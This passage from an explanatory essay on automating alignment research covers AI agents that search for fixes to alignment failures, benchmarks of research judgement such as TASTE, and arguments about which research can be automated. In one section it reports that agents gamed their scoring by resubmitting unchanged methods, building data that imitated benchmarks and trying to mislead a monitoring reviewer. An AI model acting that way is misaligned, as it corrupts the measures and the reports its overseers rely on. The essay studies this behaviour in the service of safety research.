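where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43, and one benchmark without any improvement reduces the overall score to zero. An agent therefore had to improve on all of the benchmarks. When the researchers had agents work on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

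Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They shared a literature survey and could read one another's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The gains also held for models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly all cases, in Petri's audits.

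The size of the gain varied. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. In tests of which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap on sycophancy.

### How the agents could cheat, and what the checks missed

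The agents never saw the benchmarks' questions. Before each training run, an AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Each agent also had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result.

Another monitor later read the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39, with some cases involving more than one kind. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

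The check on the models' other abilities was looser. A method failed it only if the trained model was clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The tests were short, so a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points to count. Every winning method passed, but scores for following instructions fell for all ten alignment failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times, so the methods almost certainly made the models worse at following instructions. This is a small case of Goodhart's law, because the agents improved what they were scored on while weakening an ability that the check measured too coarsely to protect.

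### The comparison with human researchers

The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both passed the check on other abilities and scored above zero.

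The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues say. The researchers saw no results and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best score from roughly 150 methods. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the top-scoring method would typically look about 8 points better than it was. That could decide a close contest, but the gap on deception was too large for it to change the result.

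A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of how much the ideas mattered. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When a computer can score an attempt within an hour or so, a poor first idea wastes little time. But researchers whose experiments take months, or concern a system that doesn't exist yet, can't try 150 ideas and keep the best, so they have to pick a good one before they see any results.

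### Choosing between proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested that kind of choice in *TASTE*. They began with 93 research proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated these proposals. The team kept 45 questions, including some of its own, and had the model write 135 new proposals in response.

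Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then judged the new proposals. For each question, four of them independently scored three proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

A pair of proposals was eligible for the benchmark if, after the discussion, one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. The benchmark used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 eligible pairs, so each proposal was limited to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

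To estimate how well a human expert would do, Baig and colleagues needed researchers who had not influenced the label. Most pairs combined answers to different questions, so often nobody else had judged both proposals. For each proposal, the team drew a score at random from the two researchers who had discussed it in the other pair, then checked which proposal scored higher, ignoring ties. If these researchers gave the preferred proposal 4 and 3 and the other one 2 and 4, two of the four possible comparisons would agree with the label, one would disagree and one would be a tie, so agreement would be two thirds. Agreement was 77 percent over the 85 pairs that allowed such a comparison. The team thinks this is a slight underestimate, because people use a five-point scale differently.

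### Why the models did badly

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60 percent of the time. The others scored about 41 percent or higher, all within the range expected from guessing. Two biases explain some of the shortfall. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs that answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points.

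Even the 60 percent may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would typically score about 60. Fable 5 improved when it had more time to reason, which is better evidence of some real ability. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent, and from 46 to 58 percent in a harder version in which it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. Models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5, did not continue this progress.

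Models do much better on a different benchmark of research judgement, from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026). The model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent runs them. The score is how much less computation the model needs than the best human expert to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 led at publication, with 2.3 times the expert's efficiency (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

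Mowshowitz suspects that TasteVal mainly measures experiment design, and that Astra's score may benefit from leaked material. If the results are roughly right, models are good at choosing the next experiment when they can see the last one's result, but bad at choosing between two untried projects. But the tasks also differ in other ways, since TasteVal gives the model a problem and scores the outcome, while TASTE depends entirely on ten people's preferences.

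### What 77 percent agreement implies

If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability p, two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77 percent then implies that a single expert is right about 87 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.87). The labels are therefore wrong for about 13 percent of pairs, and a model that always identified the better proposal would score only about 87 percent. Fable 5's score of 60 percent would mean it is right about 64 percent of the time.

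If the researchers share their mistakes, the same agreement rate can accompany much lower accuracy. Suppose they all favour proposals that resemble work their field admires, and that such proposals are better only half the time. If each researcher recognizes the resemblance 87 percent of the time, they still agree on 77 percent of the pairs, but they are right on only 50 percent. A model tested against their judgments would look more expert if it learned this shared preference than if it identified the better proposals.

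Discussion did remove some errors particular to individual researchers. Before discussion, preferences in the full dataset agreed with those of other researchers 53 percent of the time. After discussion, strongly confident preferences agreed 68 percent of the time. Both figures compare researchers with people in the other discussion pair, so the improvement did not come simply from partners persuading each other. Recordings of the discussions help explain the improvement, since about 17 percent of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal and 9 percent because someone didn't know about earlier work.

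But 23 percent came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalize, and 21 percent from weighting importance, tractability and novelty differently. Discussion can't settle what a future experiment would show. It also can't reveal an error that both people make, and the ten researchers may well share some errors because they all came from two organizations.

The 77 percent figure also describes the easy cases, where a confident researcher saw a difference of at least two points. If errors were independent, the 53 percent figure for ordinary preferences would mean that each researcher is right about 62 percent of the time. Research funders often face these harder choices, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI. One reader of the *TASTE* post objected that neither people nor models had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each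 proposal and the models could not search the web. Longer study might raise agreement, but greater agreement alone would not show that the researchers were right more often.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) give models the literature up to 2025 and compare the resulting proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models matched the communities in broad direction but fell far behind in the specific approaches they suggested. Because this comparison uses the choices of whole fields rather than the opinions of ten people, its results are harder to dismiss as noise. But a field can also follow a fashion, and this measure would reward a model for following it too, as it would have for recommending sparse autoencoders in 2023.

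### Which research can people hand over?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already asked, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which alignment research people can evaluate well enough to automate. He distinguishes work with a clear score, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual work, such as arguing about how a future system would behave. He considers conceptual work the hardest to evaluate. Evaluators can examine either the research itself or the process that produced it, and he suggests using automated empirical researchers to test and improve both approaches. These researchers could work on scalable oversight, making models' reasoning visible, and detecting scheming, and this would make it safer to automate the rest of alignment research.

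In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he says he wants automation because alignment may require a lot of work quickly, and there are few human researchers and they work slowly.

Work on the ten failures has a clear score, so the agents' success there fits his account. TASTE complicates that account. Its proposals were for empirical projects, whose results people could evaluate in the usual ways once someone had done the work. But models still found it hard to judge beforehand which project deserved the effort, and so did people, except in the clear cases. An empirical field can therefore contain a good deal of work that is as hard to evaluate as conceptual research.

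These results may mean that automation will favour research that can be scored. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the study's human researchers, so a laboratory gets far more attempts for its money on problems with a benchmark. If half of all alignment work can be scored and agents make that half ten times faster, alignment work overall goes only 1.8 times faster unless people move to the other half. Chen and colleagues expect a related problem, because the more serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each test would then take much longer, and alignment could fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

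Bowkis and colleagues worry more about false confidence than about neglect. Even if no agent is scheming, automated research on tasks that people are bad at judging could produce convincing results with serious errors that nobody notices. A commenter on their paper compared this to aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into terrain while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Better tests against the specification would not have helped. It took specialists in human error from outside the engineering teams to ask whether meeting the specification was the right measure of safety.

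A more hopeful view is that researchers can break the unmeasured work into parts that can be scored. Chen and colleagues suggest a system that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and builds a realistic test for it. They also suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI systems will have, using what was known about each past generation. Researchers could check the model's predictions for past generations because they already know which failures followed. Relying on its predictions for future systems would still assume that the next generation differs from the last in much the same way as earlier ones did.

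Chen and colleagues also tried their approach in a setting closer to a real product, having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's score in Petri audits to 65 percent with about 2,400 examples. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent. The result is impressive for so little data, but the agent was now trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer the independent check it had been in the main study.

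When the work is divided into parts, someone also has to choose the parts. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that improve the scores, and people then refine the best methods. Deciding which failures deserve a benchmark is much like deciding which proposal deserves funding. If the TASTE results are a guide, models can't yet make that choice well, and experts mostly agree on it only when one option is clearly better.
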